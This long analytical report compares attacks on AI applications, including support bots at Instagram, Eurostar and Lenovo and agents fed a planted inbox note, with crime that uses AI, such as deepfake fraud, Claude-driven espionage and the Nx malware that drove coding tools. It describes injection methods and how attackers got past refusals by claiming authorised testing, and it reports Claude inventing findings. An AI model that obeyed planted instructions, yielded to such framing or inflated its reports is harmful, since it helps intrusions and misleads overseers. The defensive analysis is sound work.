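Meta said in its letter that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the failure "wasn't due to the AI agent itself". Meta had a commercial reason to say so, since it had just begun to offer other companies an AI agent for customer service. Its description of the tool is also narrow, since the AI application as a whole failed badly, whether or not the model was at fault.

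Still, the evidence supports Meta's claim about the model. The attacker in the video asked for a service the assistant offered, and got it. He didn't disguise his message as an official instruction or talk the assistant out of a rule. Simon Willison (2026), who has written about prompt injection for years, thought the case hardly qualified as prompt injection.

Willison didn't excuse Meta, and advised against connecting a support bot to anything that lets it hand over an account in one step. Other critics blamed the decision to automate. 404 Media saw an "extreme risk" in leaving critical functions to a chatbot, especially since victims said they had no way to reach a human. Techdirt's *Meta Admits Its ‘AI’ Helped Hackers Compromise 20,000 Instagram Accounts* called it stunning incompetence to rush such a bot into service across roughly three billion accounts.

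Schneier expected Meta to have blocked this tactic, but wrote that there are many others and that they "cannot be blocked as a class". He considers chatbots "not trustworthy enough for this application". He is right about tactics that work by persuading a model. But if the reset system itself checks the requested address against those the owner has already set up, no wording will get it to send a link anywhere else. A commenter on Schneier's post similarly recommended that the system send reset emails only to those addresses and that the model never handle the reset codes.

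The strict comparison that the reader proposes shuts out people who have lost access to their old email address, and they are among those who most need help with recovery. Somebody then has to judge whether a stranger with a new address is the rightful owner. If a model makes that judgement, Schneier's objection applies in full. Human employees make mistakes here too. Krebs on Security quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Black Lotus Labs, who compares tricking a bot with the old practice of tricking support staff.

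Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) makes a different argument against automation. An employee who approves a fraudulent request gives away one account, whereas an automated process repeats the mistake around the clock for anyone who finds it. That is true, but it applies to automation of any kind. A web form that took a username and an email address and used the same faulty reset system would have given away accounts just as fast.

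### Eurostar, Lenovo and the chat window

Ross Donald, head of testing at the British security company Pen Test Partners, found four flaws in the train operator Eurostar's chatbot. Pen Test Partners published the findings on 22 December 2025, and *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes the flaws.

The chatbot's guardrail checked each message and attached a digital signature to those that passed. But the customer's browser kept the conversation history, and the server verified only the newest signature, so Donald could forge the earlier messages. He used them to extract the system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

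The system prompt instructed the model to write its answers in HTML, the language of web pages, so that they could contain links. The chat window ran whatever HTML it received, so Donald could get the bot to send him working code. This was harmless in itself because the code ran only in his own browser. But the server also accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages, and Donald thought an attacker might combine the two flaws to run code in another customer's chat. He didn't try it because reading other people's chats would have gone beyond the permitted test.

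Nobody lost anything, and Eurostar told City AM (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*) that the bot had no access to other systems and that customer data sat behind a login. The developer mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications, argues that most of the findings aren't vulnerabilities, because getting round the guardrail of such a bot only changes what it writes, and companies such as Anthropic publish some of their system prompts voluntarily. The developer accepts one clear bug, the unfiltered HTML, but rates it as minor because Donald could attack only himself. This opinion deserves some weight, since somebody who works on a testing tool has little reason to play down chatbot flaws. Donald didn't consider the flaws extremely serious either, and worried more about what would happen once the bot could reach bookings or accounts.

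Eurostar also handled the report badly. Pen Test Partners wrote to it on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no reply. When the testers tried again through LinkedIn, they learned that Eurostar had outsourced its reporting process in the meantime and had no record of their message. At one point Eurostar suggested that they were attempting blackmail. It eventually fixed the flaws, although Donald wrote that he couldn't tell whether it had fixed every one completely. He called the necessary fixes "not exotic".

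mldangelo notes that the unfiltered HTML would have mattered much more if Eurostar's support staff had been reading the chats. Researchers had already shown this at the computer maker Lenovo. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how its researchers sent Lenovo's support bot, Lena, a single message that made it reply with code. The code gave them the session cookies that kept Lenovo's support employees logged in. Fisher's *Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (2025) explains that an attacker could have used a cookie to enter the support system, read live chats and perhaps search old ones. Fisher saw no sign that any criminal had done so, and Lenovo secured the system after Cybernews reported the flaw.

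The technique, cross-site scripting, has existed for decades, according to BetaNews' *Lenovo's Lena AI chatbot had weakness that let attackers hijack sessions*. Usually, a visitor leaves code in a comment or a form, and the code runs in the next reader's browser. London Loves Tech's *Lenovo’s AI chatbot just opened the door to the next big cyberstorm* (2025) argues that the Lena case is more than a revival of an old flaw, because the chatbot itself wrote the harmful output at the attacker's request.

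The objection is partly right. Web developers learn never to display a visitor's text as code. But a bot's reply appears to come from the company, so it's easy to forget that a visitor can influence every word of it. A filter on incoming messages may not help, because a customer can describe what he wants in ordinary language and have the model write the code. The usual remedy still applies, which is for the page to treat the reply as plain text and create any links itself. Eurostar and Lenovo both neglected this, and Willing mentions that researchers got similar code out of a bot from Yellow.ai, a chatbot vendor that has since fixed the flaw.

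Some leaks don't require a message to the bot. The ACTION Institute, a US research centre for AI and cybersecurity, studied 20 chatbot plugins. Three of them, found on more than 500 websites, included the system prompt in requests sent from the visitor's browser, so any visitor who inspected those requests could read it.

### Google's Dialogflow CX

*Rogue Agent*, published in July 2026 by the security company Varonis, describes a flaw in how Dialogflow CX, a Google platform for building customer service bots, ran companies' own code. Developers can add short programs called Code Blocks to a bot, for example to check what a customer has entered. Google runs these programs on its own servers, and all the bots in a company's project that used Code Blocks shared one environment. A Code Block in one bot could replace the file that ran the Code Blocks of all the others.

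Anyone allowed to edit one bot that used Code Blocks could therefore take control of every other bot in the project that used them. An attacker could read conversations as they happened and make the bots send messages, such as a request to re-enter a password. Customers would have had no reason to doubt such a message, because it came from the company's real bot. The original edit to the bot left traces, but Google's logs didn't record the replaced file, and deployers couldn't inspect the environment.

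The Hacker News (2026) says the attack "did not touch the model at all". It adds that the attacker needed editing rights, so he would realistically have been a dishonest employee or someone who had broken into a developer's account. Varonis tried the attack only on its own bots and knows of no real case. Google likewise told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*).

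Varonis, which sells security products, presents the case as a sign of how AI creates more opportunities for attack. But the attack would have worked the same way if Google had offered web forms with Code Blocks in the same shared environment. The platform has had other flaws of this kind. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-12952*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes one that let developers extend their rights from one bot to a whole project. Google fixed it in February 2025. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes a missing authorisation check, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, that could let certain users take over a project by importing a malicious file. Google fixed it in March 2026.

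These cases support the claim that the flaws are ordinary, but they also show the limits of advising deployers to do ordinary security work. A deployer could do little except restrict who could edit its bots, because only Google could repair the shared environment. Google received Varonis's report in November 2025, issued a partial fix in April 2026 and completed the fix in June.

### How support agents verify identity

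Companies had trouble telling customers from impostors long before they used AI. At the DEF CON 34 hacker conference in 2026, Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, gave a talk on how AI support agents deal with this problem. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that the research earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws, "in just a few weekends". The payments suggest that companies took the findings seriously, but they don't show that criminals had used the same methods, and the article describes tests rather than thefts from customers.

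Many of the tests found gaps between two pieces of software. Some agents accepted the sender address displayed in an email, which a sender can fake. In another case, the mail system verified one address but the agent used a different one to find the account, so the attacker passed the check with his own address and received somebody else's data.

One agent required a code sent to the account owner's inbox and allowed only a few guesses. The limit applied to the email address exactly as typed, so typing the same address slightly differently gave three more guesses. Phone support was often weaker. Some automated phone lines accept the caller's number as proof of identity, which callers can fake. Others ask for the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible combinations, and the article reports that an attacker took over an account by trying them. None of these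 methods requires fooling a model, and a form or telephone menu with the same rules would fail too.

Other tests depended on the agent's ability to read. In one, the attacker sent an email quoting a fake earlier reply in which the company approved a refund. The company's support software displayed the quotation as a genuine message from staff, and the agent issued a $4,200 refund. A plain web form would have ignored the quotation, but a hurried employee might have believed it too, and the software's attribution of the attacker's text to staff is an ordinary bug.

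The attack on the support inbox depended on the model, because software that only filed incoming emails would not have followed the attacker's instructions. He sent an agent a short, harmless-looking note about what to do with the next email from a certain service, then asked that service to reset the password for the company's account. When the login code arrived, the agent followed the note and sent him the code.

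De Ceukelaire also showed that having a person approve the agent's actions isn't always a safeguard. An email can contain two versions of its text, so the employee may see a routine request while the agent reads something else. The employee then approves an action without seeing what prompted it.

### Results of the web-form test

The table applies the test to the main flaws in these cases.

| Flaw | Known harm | Would it remain with a plain web form? |
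|---|---|---|
| Instagram sends a reset link to an address that isn't on the account | Up to 20,225 accounts taken over | Yes |
| Dialogflow CX lets one bot's code replace the file that runs the others' | None | Yes |
| A phone line accepts a caller's number or a guessable answer as proof of identity | None beyond tests | Yes |
| Eurostar's server accepts made-up conversation identifiers | None | Yes |
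| Eurostar's server trusts messages that the customer has altered | None; a tester saw the system prompt | Partly: a form has no model to mislead with a false history |
| Lenovo's support system runs code from the bot's reply | None beyond tests | Partly: a form could pass on a visitor's code but wouldn't write any |
| Support software presents a forged quotation as a real approval | None beyond tests | Partly: a form would ignore it, but a person might not |
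| An agent obeys a note planted in the support inbox | None beyond tests | No |

Tenable's booking agent, which showed anyone the card details for any reservation, is also a "yes" case. The injections through public forms at Microsoft and Salesforce are "no" cases, because a form that only stores a stranger's text can't carry out instructions in it.

The only flaw in the table with known victims gets a "yes", as this view would predict. The attackers who did the most damage could simply ask, so they didn't have to outwit a model. But this is a single case, and the table isn't a fair sample of attacks, because researchers look for flaws that will interest an audience and journalists prefer well-known companies. The table is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that *most* attacks exploit ordinary flaws.

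The test also favours the view, because it assumes that the company would have given the form the same powers as the bot. That seems unlikely in Meta's case, because a public page with a box labelled "send my password link to this new address" would have alarmed the first tester who saw it. Nobody can tell what a bot can do by looking at a chat window. Companies may also give a bot wide access because they can't predict what people will ask for. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster at DEF CON 34, Beede reports on a month of testing two assistants that a company's own staff used. The assistants carried out requests with the rights of a powerful shared account when they should have used those of the person asking. Programmers know that mistake well, but an assistant that connects to email, code and internal documents gives them many more chances to make it.

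So a flaw can be ordinary and still be there because of the AI. Meta has a large and experienced security staff and still missed the Instagram bug, so the case doesn't show that a company's existing security is good enough. Every new bot is another way into the company's old systems, and someone has to repeat the old checks for each one.

The balance between old and new flaws may also shift. Attackers didn't need sophisticated methods when they could take over an Instagram account by asking politely. As deployers add the missing checks, the attacks that still work will increasingly be those in the "no" row, where an agent that is authorized to act reads an email containing an attacker's instructions.

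## The view that criminals using AI are the greater danger

People who see AI-enabled attacks as the greater danger argue that these attacks threaten every firm with an email address and a bank account, whether or not it runs any AI. AI also lets one criminal target many more firms than before. Police and banks already count fraud losses in billions, whereas the FBI's list of crime types has no entry for attacks on AI applications.

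It's hard to dispute that criminals using AI are the greater danger to a small shop whose bot can only read the help pages, because a single fraudulent transfer can put the shop out of business.

### How AI changes fraud and hacking

A phishing email is meant to get its reader to open a harmful link or give away a password. Criminals used to choose between sending the same clumsy message to a million people and spending an hour writing a convincing message to one person. A language model can write each of the million a different, fluent message in their own language and answer the replies.

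Impersonation has changed in a similar way. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to pay money into the wrong account. This used to work mainly by email, because few criminals could imitate a particular manager on the phone. Software can now clone a person's voice from recordings and imitate their face in deepfake video. According to Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025), 62% of organisations had faced at least one deepfake attack in the past year.

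AI agents are the main change in how criminals break into computers. Hackers have long had tools that scan a website for weak points, but a skilled person had to read the results and decide what to try next. An agent can run the tool, read the results, choose the next step and continue for hours. Security researchers at Cisco Talos studied prompt logs that hackers had accidentally left exposed and found that some hackers were using AI to write sophisticated malicious code. Both experts and beginners were using AI models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

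*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, shows how cheap attacks using AI have become. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI agents to attack more than 1,200 shopping websites in September and October 2026. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, usually after about 23 hours of work on each. Fagerland estimated that the AI cost roughly $5,000 in total, which comes to about $4 per attempt and $50 per success.

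Few skilled hackers would have spent 23 hours on a small shop's website, because they were unlikely to steal enough to pay for their time. When a successful attack costs $50, almost any shop is worth attacking. This is the best reason to expect AI to bring more attacks on firms that used to be too small to bother with.

The story is weaker evidence of harm. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere, one of the victims, had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had entered only a separate site with product support information. But in September the security company Gambit documented break-ins by AI agents at 25 companies, in which other criminals stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

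### What the official loss figures count

In 2025 the FBI received about a million complaints about internet crime from people and businesses. The losses came to $20.9 billion, up 26% from the year before. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) labels 22,364 of the complaints "AI related". These account for $893 million, or about 4% of the losses.

| Type of crime | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
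|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar confidence scams | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Data breach | $435 million | $4.3 million | 1.0% |
| Ransomware | $32 million | $0 | 0% |
| All types | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

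A complaint gets the label if it contains any reference to AI. This misses victims who never realised they were talking to a machine, and the FBI thinks there are many of them. It also includes people who only guessed that the criminal had used AI. By this definition, a complaint about fake shares in an AI company would also qualify. So would a complaint from someone whose account a support bot had given away, although that is an attack on an AI application. Actual losses to AI-enabled crime could therefore be higher or lower than the $893 million. The label is also new, so there are no earlier figures to show a trend, and the FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only about $799 million of the total.

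The table also weakens the claim that these losses should worry every firm. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and its victims are mostly people investing their own savings. Business email compromise is the type most obviously aimed at companies, and only 135 of its 24,768 complaints mention AI. The average loss in those 135 was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 for all complaints of that type. Perhaps AI helps criminals steal larger sums, or perhaps companies investigate large thefts more thoroughly and are more likely to notice the AI.

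The figure of zero losses for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, is little reassurance. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and the FBI's ransomware figures leave out lost business and repair costs. Some victims also report no amount at all.

The nearest British equivalent is the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026), which puts losses to payment fraud in 2025 at £1.28 billion, up 4%. All of the increase came from authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the victim into making the payment. These losses rose 19% to £576 million. UK Finance sorts them into eight types of scam, none of which is defined by the use of AI. Its press release (2026) includes the opinion that criminals are using "advances like AI" to drive the surge.

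The detailed figures don't fit that opinion very well. Voice cloning and deepfakes ought to help most with impersonation, but losses from impersonation fell. CEO fraud, in which the criminal poses as the victim's boss, cost £5.6 million, the least since 2021. Losses from criminals posing as the police or a bank were the lowest since 2020. Businesses and other organisations lost £75.6 million to authorised fraud of all types, 11% less than in 2024, although they reported 13% more cases. The growth came from fake investments, goods that never arrive, romance scams and advance fees.

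UK Finance partly credits the banks' defences, such as checking that the name a customer types matches the name on the receiving account. That check works however convincing the voice on the phone was. Fraud through telephone banking fell to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, and UK Finance says software that recognises customers' voices remains effective there, though fewer people now bank by phone. AI may well have made impersonation more convincing, but in Britain in 2025 it didn't outweigh better defences.

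### A deepfake, a spy campaign and an amateur

Annual totals can hide how much a single fraud can cost. The best-known deepfake payment fraud happened in early 2024 at Arup, a British engineering company. Hong Kong police said an employee in Arup's office there received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Arup said nobody had broken into its systems.

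This one theft was more than three times as large as all the CEO fraud that UK Finance recorded in 2025. The risk can therefore be serious even when the total for one year is low.

The second case involved no payment. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and confirms "a handful" of successful intrusions.

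The group's own software divided each attack into small jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. It presented each job as routine technical work, so no copy was given the whole plan, and the group's members claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms. Claude searched for weaknesses, wrote programs to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. People chose the targets and approved the important steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic estimates Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work.

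Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the spies had to check everything. They also relied overwhelmingly on freely available security tools. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and uses the case to recommend AI for defence, which it sells. But Anthropic had the records of what the group asked Claude to do, and no obvious reason to invent such an embarrassing story.

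Anthropic predicted that less experienced attackers would soon be able to do the same. In 2026 one did, using a server he had broken into as a base for further attacks. The server's owner copied the attacker's files before removing him. The files contained more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that they included records of break-ins at 14 or more companies.

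The attacker was clearly an amateur. He gave Claude instructions as vague as "recon this", and it researched the target, wrote the code and collected the data. He also asked it to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. The agents objected only ten times in all those sessions, and he usually got round an objection by repeating, in milder words, that he was doing an authorised security test. Because real testers say the same thing every day, the OALABS researchers oppose stricter refusals, which would hinder defenders while attackers could switch to a less restrictive model.

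Claude ranked the victims by how much ransom they might pay, in a document called "Goldmine". But the logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any money. To profit from a break-in, he still had to sell the data, threaten someone convincingly or move stolen money without getting caught.

### What Claude Mythos Preview changed

Anthropic announced a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, by the US think tank CSIS. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before criminals got something similar.

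The announcement strengthened the case for putting AI-enabled attacks first, because even companies that have never bought AI use browsers and operating systems. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by IAPS, another think tank, urged governments to treat such models as a national security risk requiring urgent action. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. Some noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that its release hadn't led to a catastrophe.

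*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence in June. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing a way to exploit it, two skills that people tend to lump together.

Epoch combined about 15 tests of exploiting flaws into one scale and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Part of the disagreement came from comparisons that used either an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, or tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*).

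The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May was 262% above the 2025 level. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of credit for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on them. The maintainers of curl, widely used software for transferring data, had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage at finding flaws probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws mattered.

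Ordinary companies therefore have to install security updates faster. Attackers can learn from an update where the old flaw was, and a model that is good at exploiting known flaws lets them attack sooner after its release. Epoch likewise expects that companies would need to repair flaws much faster if such models became widely available. If the earlier trend continued, other models would reach Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, so the restricted release could give defenders a head start of only some months.

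The attacks on ordinary firms didn't depend on Mythos. The amateur used Claude Opus 4.5 and a version of GPT-5.2, both at least one generation old when OALABS wrote about him. The hacker who attacked 1,200 shopping sites apparently used Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Mythos is a good reason to take AI-enabled hacking seriously, but a planted review or a missing authorisation check in a company's own bot is just as dangerous as it was before.

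### How much would have happened without AI

Every type of fraud in the FBI's table is older than today's AI. If a criminal uses a language model to write emails that he would otherwise have written himself, the loss counts as AI-related, but AI didn't cause it. Estimating the losses that AI caused requires knowing how much more criminals steal with it than without it. If AI increases their takings by a quarter, a fifth of the $893 million, about $180 million, wouldn't have been lost without it. If it doubles their takings, that share rises to half. The FBI's figures can't show how large the increase is. The same calculation applies to any AI-related losses that victims didn't notice.

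Arup is a clearer case, because the fake video call overcame the employee's suspicion of the message. But criminals were persuading employees to make large transfers long before deepfakes existed, and judging by the FBI's figures, they still mostly do it without any AI that the victims notice.

AI made the most difference to the amateur, who probably couldn't have broken into 14 companies alone. The state-sponsored group could presumably have hired more hackers, so AI mainly saved them time and labour. The evidence for the view therefore has a gap, because most of the measured financial losses come from old kinds of fraud that might have happened without AI, while the intrusions that most clearly depended on AI have few documented losses. The 600,000 stolen card records are an exception, and others may soon follow, because the cheap mass attacks began only in 2026 and the latest official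 figures stop at the end of 2025.

### What the defences protect

Most of the defences are familiar. Against ransomware, the FBI recommends backups that attackers can't alter, no default passwords, a second proof of identity at login, and accounts limited to what their owners need. Against someone impersonating the finance director, the company can require a second person to approve large payments and have someone confirm the request by calling a number already on file.

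Some old habits no longer help, though. Employees who learned to spot phishing by its bad grammar will miss a well-written email, and seeing someone's face on video no longer proves who they are. Companies should rely less on employees' suspicions and more on rules that apply even when nothing seems wrong. Monthly updates may also be too slow when an AI agent can try a newly published flaw on a thousand sites overnight.

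Some of this spending also protects a company's AI application. To exploit the flaw that Varonis found in Google's Dialogflow CX, an outsider would first have had to break into a developer's account, which two-factor authentication makes harder. Updating the web server protects the chat page that runs on it. Giving accounts only the rights they need would limit the damage from a hijacked bot, if the company applies that rule to the bot's tools as well as to its staff.

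Much of a company's general security spending does little to protect its bot. Training the accounts department to distrust urgent calls won't stop a support bot from emailing customer records to a stranger, and backups can't make leaked data private again. A rule that two people must approve a payment doesn't apply to a $200 refund that the bot issues on its own. Even a company that considers fraud the larger danger can't assume that its general security budget covers a bot that can look up orders or pay refunds.

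The agents that employees use for their own work belong in both budgets. The amateur had stolen his copy of Claude Code from a software developer who used it to build websites, and he had several more in his files that he had stolen from other people.

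## The view that the two kinds of attack are merging

If an attacker gets a shop's support bot to send phishing emails, the bot is both the target of an attack on the shop and a tool for attacking the people who receive the emails. People who think the two kinds of attack are merging expect cases like this to become more common, and doubt that real attacks can still be sorted into attacks on AI and attacks that use it.

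The two kinds of attack could always overlap. Schröer and colleagues point out that a criminal can jailbreak an ordinary assistant such as ChatGPT to get help attacking somebody else. People who think the two kinds are merging go further. They argue that a serious attack has several steps, and that AI may be the tool at one step, the target at the next and a tool again after that, so classifying the whole attack as one kind leaves out most of what happened.

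### Claude against ChatGPT

In July 2026, three researchers at the security company Hacktron used Anthropic's Claude to get into the ChatGPT accounts of OpenAI employees. The researchers, who write under the usernames rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, described how they did it in *Hacking OpenAI*, published on 13 September 2026.

The researchers began with OpenAI's help forum, which runs on software called Discourse. They suspected that control of the forum would give them a way into OpenAI's other services, because people sign in to it with their OpenAI accounts. Discourse was a hard target, so they looked at the software it relies on. When someone uploaded a picture in the HEIC or HEIF format, the forum passed it to an image-processing library called libheif. On 23 July the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect the installed copy of libheif, and it found that some security fixes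 were missing. A specially made picture could therefore corrupt the server's memory and let an attacker run programs on it.

Opus 4.8 couldn't turn this into an attack that worked reliably on a standard Discourse forum. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, the researchers used it to get a working attack overnight, according to Bradbury (2026) in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*.

Once the researchers controlled the forum, a mistake in OpenAI's sign-in system gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had logged in there. One employee's Codex was connected to the company's internal code. To prove they had access without reading anything secret, the researchers had it propose a harmless change to that code. The whole attack took less than 72 hours.

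The attackers used Claude as their tool and first targeted a web forum. They then targeted ChatGPT and Codex accounts, and used Codex as a second tool. The final victim was OpenAI. This is good evidence that the two kinds of attack are merging, although the attackers were researchers who reported what they found.

The two flaws were in image software and a sign-in system, and the researchers didn't need to deceive ChatGPT's model. The case is therefore poor evidence that language models are easy to fool, although CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) linked it to concerns about "the vulnerability of leading large language models to cyberattacks". The same sign-in mistake would have exposed accounts at a company that had nothing to do with AI. AI made the consequences worse, because people connect ChatGPT and Codex to their email, Slack messages and code.

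### The Nx package and its victims' coding tools

Nx is a set of programming tools that developers install about six million times a week from npm, a public library of software packages. On 26 August 2025 an attacker published malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours.

The attacker got in through an ordinary flaw that didn't involve a language model. Strumpflohner, writing for Nx in *S1ngularity*, explains that the project automatically checked the title of every change that outsiders proposed, and that the check could run text in the title as commands. The attacker proposed a change with commands in its title and used them to steal the key that let Nx publish on npm. As in SQL injection, a program treated a stranger's text as instructions.

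The language models came in on the victims' computers. When a developer installed a malicious version, it ran a program that collected passwords and access keys. The program also looked for three AI coding tools, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, and told any it found to list files that might contain something valuable. It started them in modes meant to skip the usual requests for the user's permission. Then it posted what it had collected on public pages under the victim's own GitHub account, where anybody could read it. (GitHub is a website where developers store and share code.)

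The attacker used AI tools that belonged to his victims. He didn't need a planted document to manipulate the tools, because his program was already running on the developer's computer and could give the coding tool instructions just as the developer would. The first target was Nx's publishing key, and the final victims were the developers who installed the package and the companies they worked for.

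*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the security company Wiz, reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. The attacker then used stolen GitHub keys to make over 6,700 private code repositories public, from at least 480 accounts. Two thirds of those accounts belonged to organisations.

AI accounted for little of what was stolen. In Wiz's data on more than a thousand victims, only about half had one of the three AI tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini's default settings, which confine it to the folder the developer is working in, stopped nearly a quarter of its searches. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI step succeeded in under a quarter of cases, and the 20,000 leaked files contained fewer than 100 different working secrets. The victims lost more than 2,000 secrets altogether, so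 the malware's ordinary code must have taken most of them.

The attacker rewrote his request to the tools at least twice during those four hours. One version described the task as an authorised security test, and Wiz found that this wording led to refusals. The amateur who broke into 14 companies with stolen Claude Code made the same claim successfully, but he could argue when an agent objected, whereas the Nx malware sent its request and did not respond to refusals. Coding tools have also become far more capable since August 2025, so the low success rate is a poor guide to how a similar attack would go now.

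In a case from Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, an attacker went from one developer's computer to full control of a company's cloud systems in less than 72 hours. According to Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions*, a malicious npm package stole a GitHub key, and the malware used an AI tool on the computer for one step, picking out interesting files. The attacker used the key to enter the company's code repositories, then exploited a link between GitHub and the company's cloud to get temporary access there. That access came with far too many rights, which let the attacker gain administrator powers, steal data and damage the live systems.

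### Stolen access to AI accounts

A company that builds on somebody else's model usually has an API key, a secret code that its software sends with every request so that the model provider knows whom to bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests straight to the provider, without using the company's chatbot, and the company pays for them.

Unit 42, the research and incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this "token jacking" and has handled a growing number of cases. It blames the high price of AI, which makes stolen access easy to sell, and billing that sets no limit on usage by default. Smith reports in *AI Token Jacking* that in one of Unit 42's cases the unauthorised use cost nearly $1 million before the victim contained it. Some keys reach unofficial resellers within minutes. The security company Sysdig describes one marketplace that sold stolen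 access through Telegram and Discord and took payment by PayPal or cryptocurrency.

Criminals can also reach AI models through company cloud accounts. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May 2026 that the security company CrowdStrike investigated. A criminal had a long-lasting key to a cloud account and wanted to use its AI models. The account's settings blocked him at first, so he gave himself more permissions to get past the block. He then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

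These thefts are hard to classify as either kind of attack. The thief might not make an AI application misbehave or use AI to get the key. He steals AI access because it is worth money, much as he might steal electricity. If he resells it to someone who only wants cheap help with homework, the theft is neither an attack on an AI application nor an AI-enabled attack.

Stolen access to a model becomes part of an AI-enabled attack when the thief or a buyer uses the model against somebody else, as one amateur did with the Claude Code he had stolen from a web developer. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports another case, in which an intruder broke into an organisation's cloud and set up a group of AI agents there. The agents collected thousands of login credentials in under six hours and fixed their own technical problems.

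Stolen keys also connect these cases to the Nx attack, which used its victims' own AI tools. Most of the working secrets that Wiz found in the leaked files were keys for AI services, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, or for cloud platforms. These keys could be used to run up AI bills in the victims' names.

### The reply that the line sorts duties

Defenders of the distinction can argue that its purpose is to divide duties, not to classify whole attacks. On this view, only the deployer can repair its own AI application, whereas everyone has to prepare for criminals who use AI. NIST's Secure and Thwart areas reflect the same division. An attack that combines the two kinds calls for both sets of defences, just as car owners still need locks and banks still need safes when robbers use stolen cars.

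Schröer and colleagues give a practical reason to keep such categories apart. Each layer of an AI application has its own weaknesses and needs its own safeguards. They warn that mislabelling a system can lead people to misjudge the threats to it and choose weak defences.

Many attacks also belong to only one of the two kinds. The deepfake call that cost Arup US$25 million involved none of Arup's AI applications, and the people who took over Instagram accounts needed no AI of their own. The mixed cases here were picked because they are mixed, so they can't show that such attacks are becoming the norm.

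The table sets out who could have done something about each of them.

| Case | AI the attacker used | First target | Final victim | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacktron's research | Claude, then an employee's Codex | OpenAI's help forum | OpenAI | OpenAI for the sign-in system, Discourse for the forum |
| Nx | Coding tools on the victims' computers | Nx's publishing key | Developers and their employers | Nx, npm, GitHub, the makers of the coding tools, and the victims |
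| The amateur's break-ins | Stolen copies of coding agents | A web developer | At least 14 companies | The developer for the stolen access, each company for its own systems |

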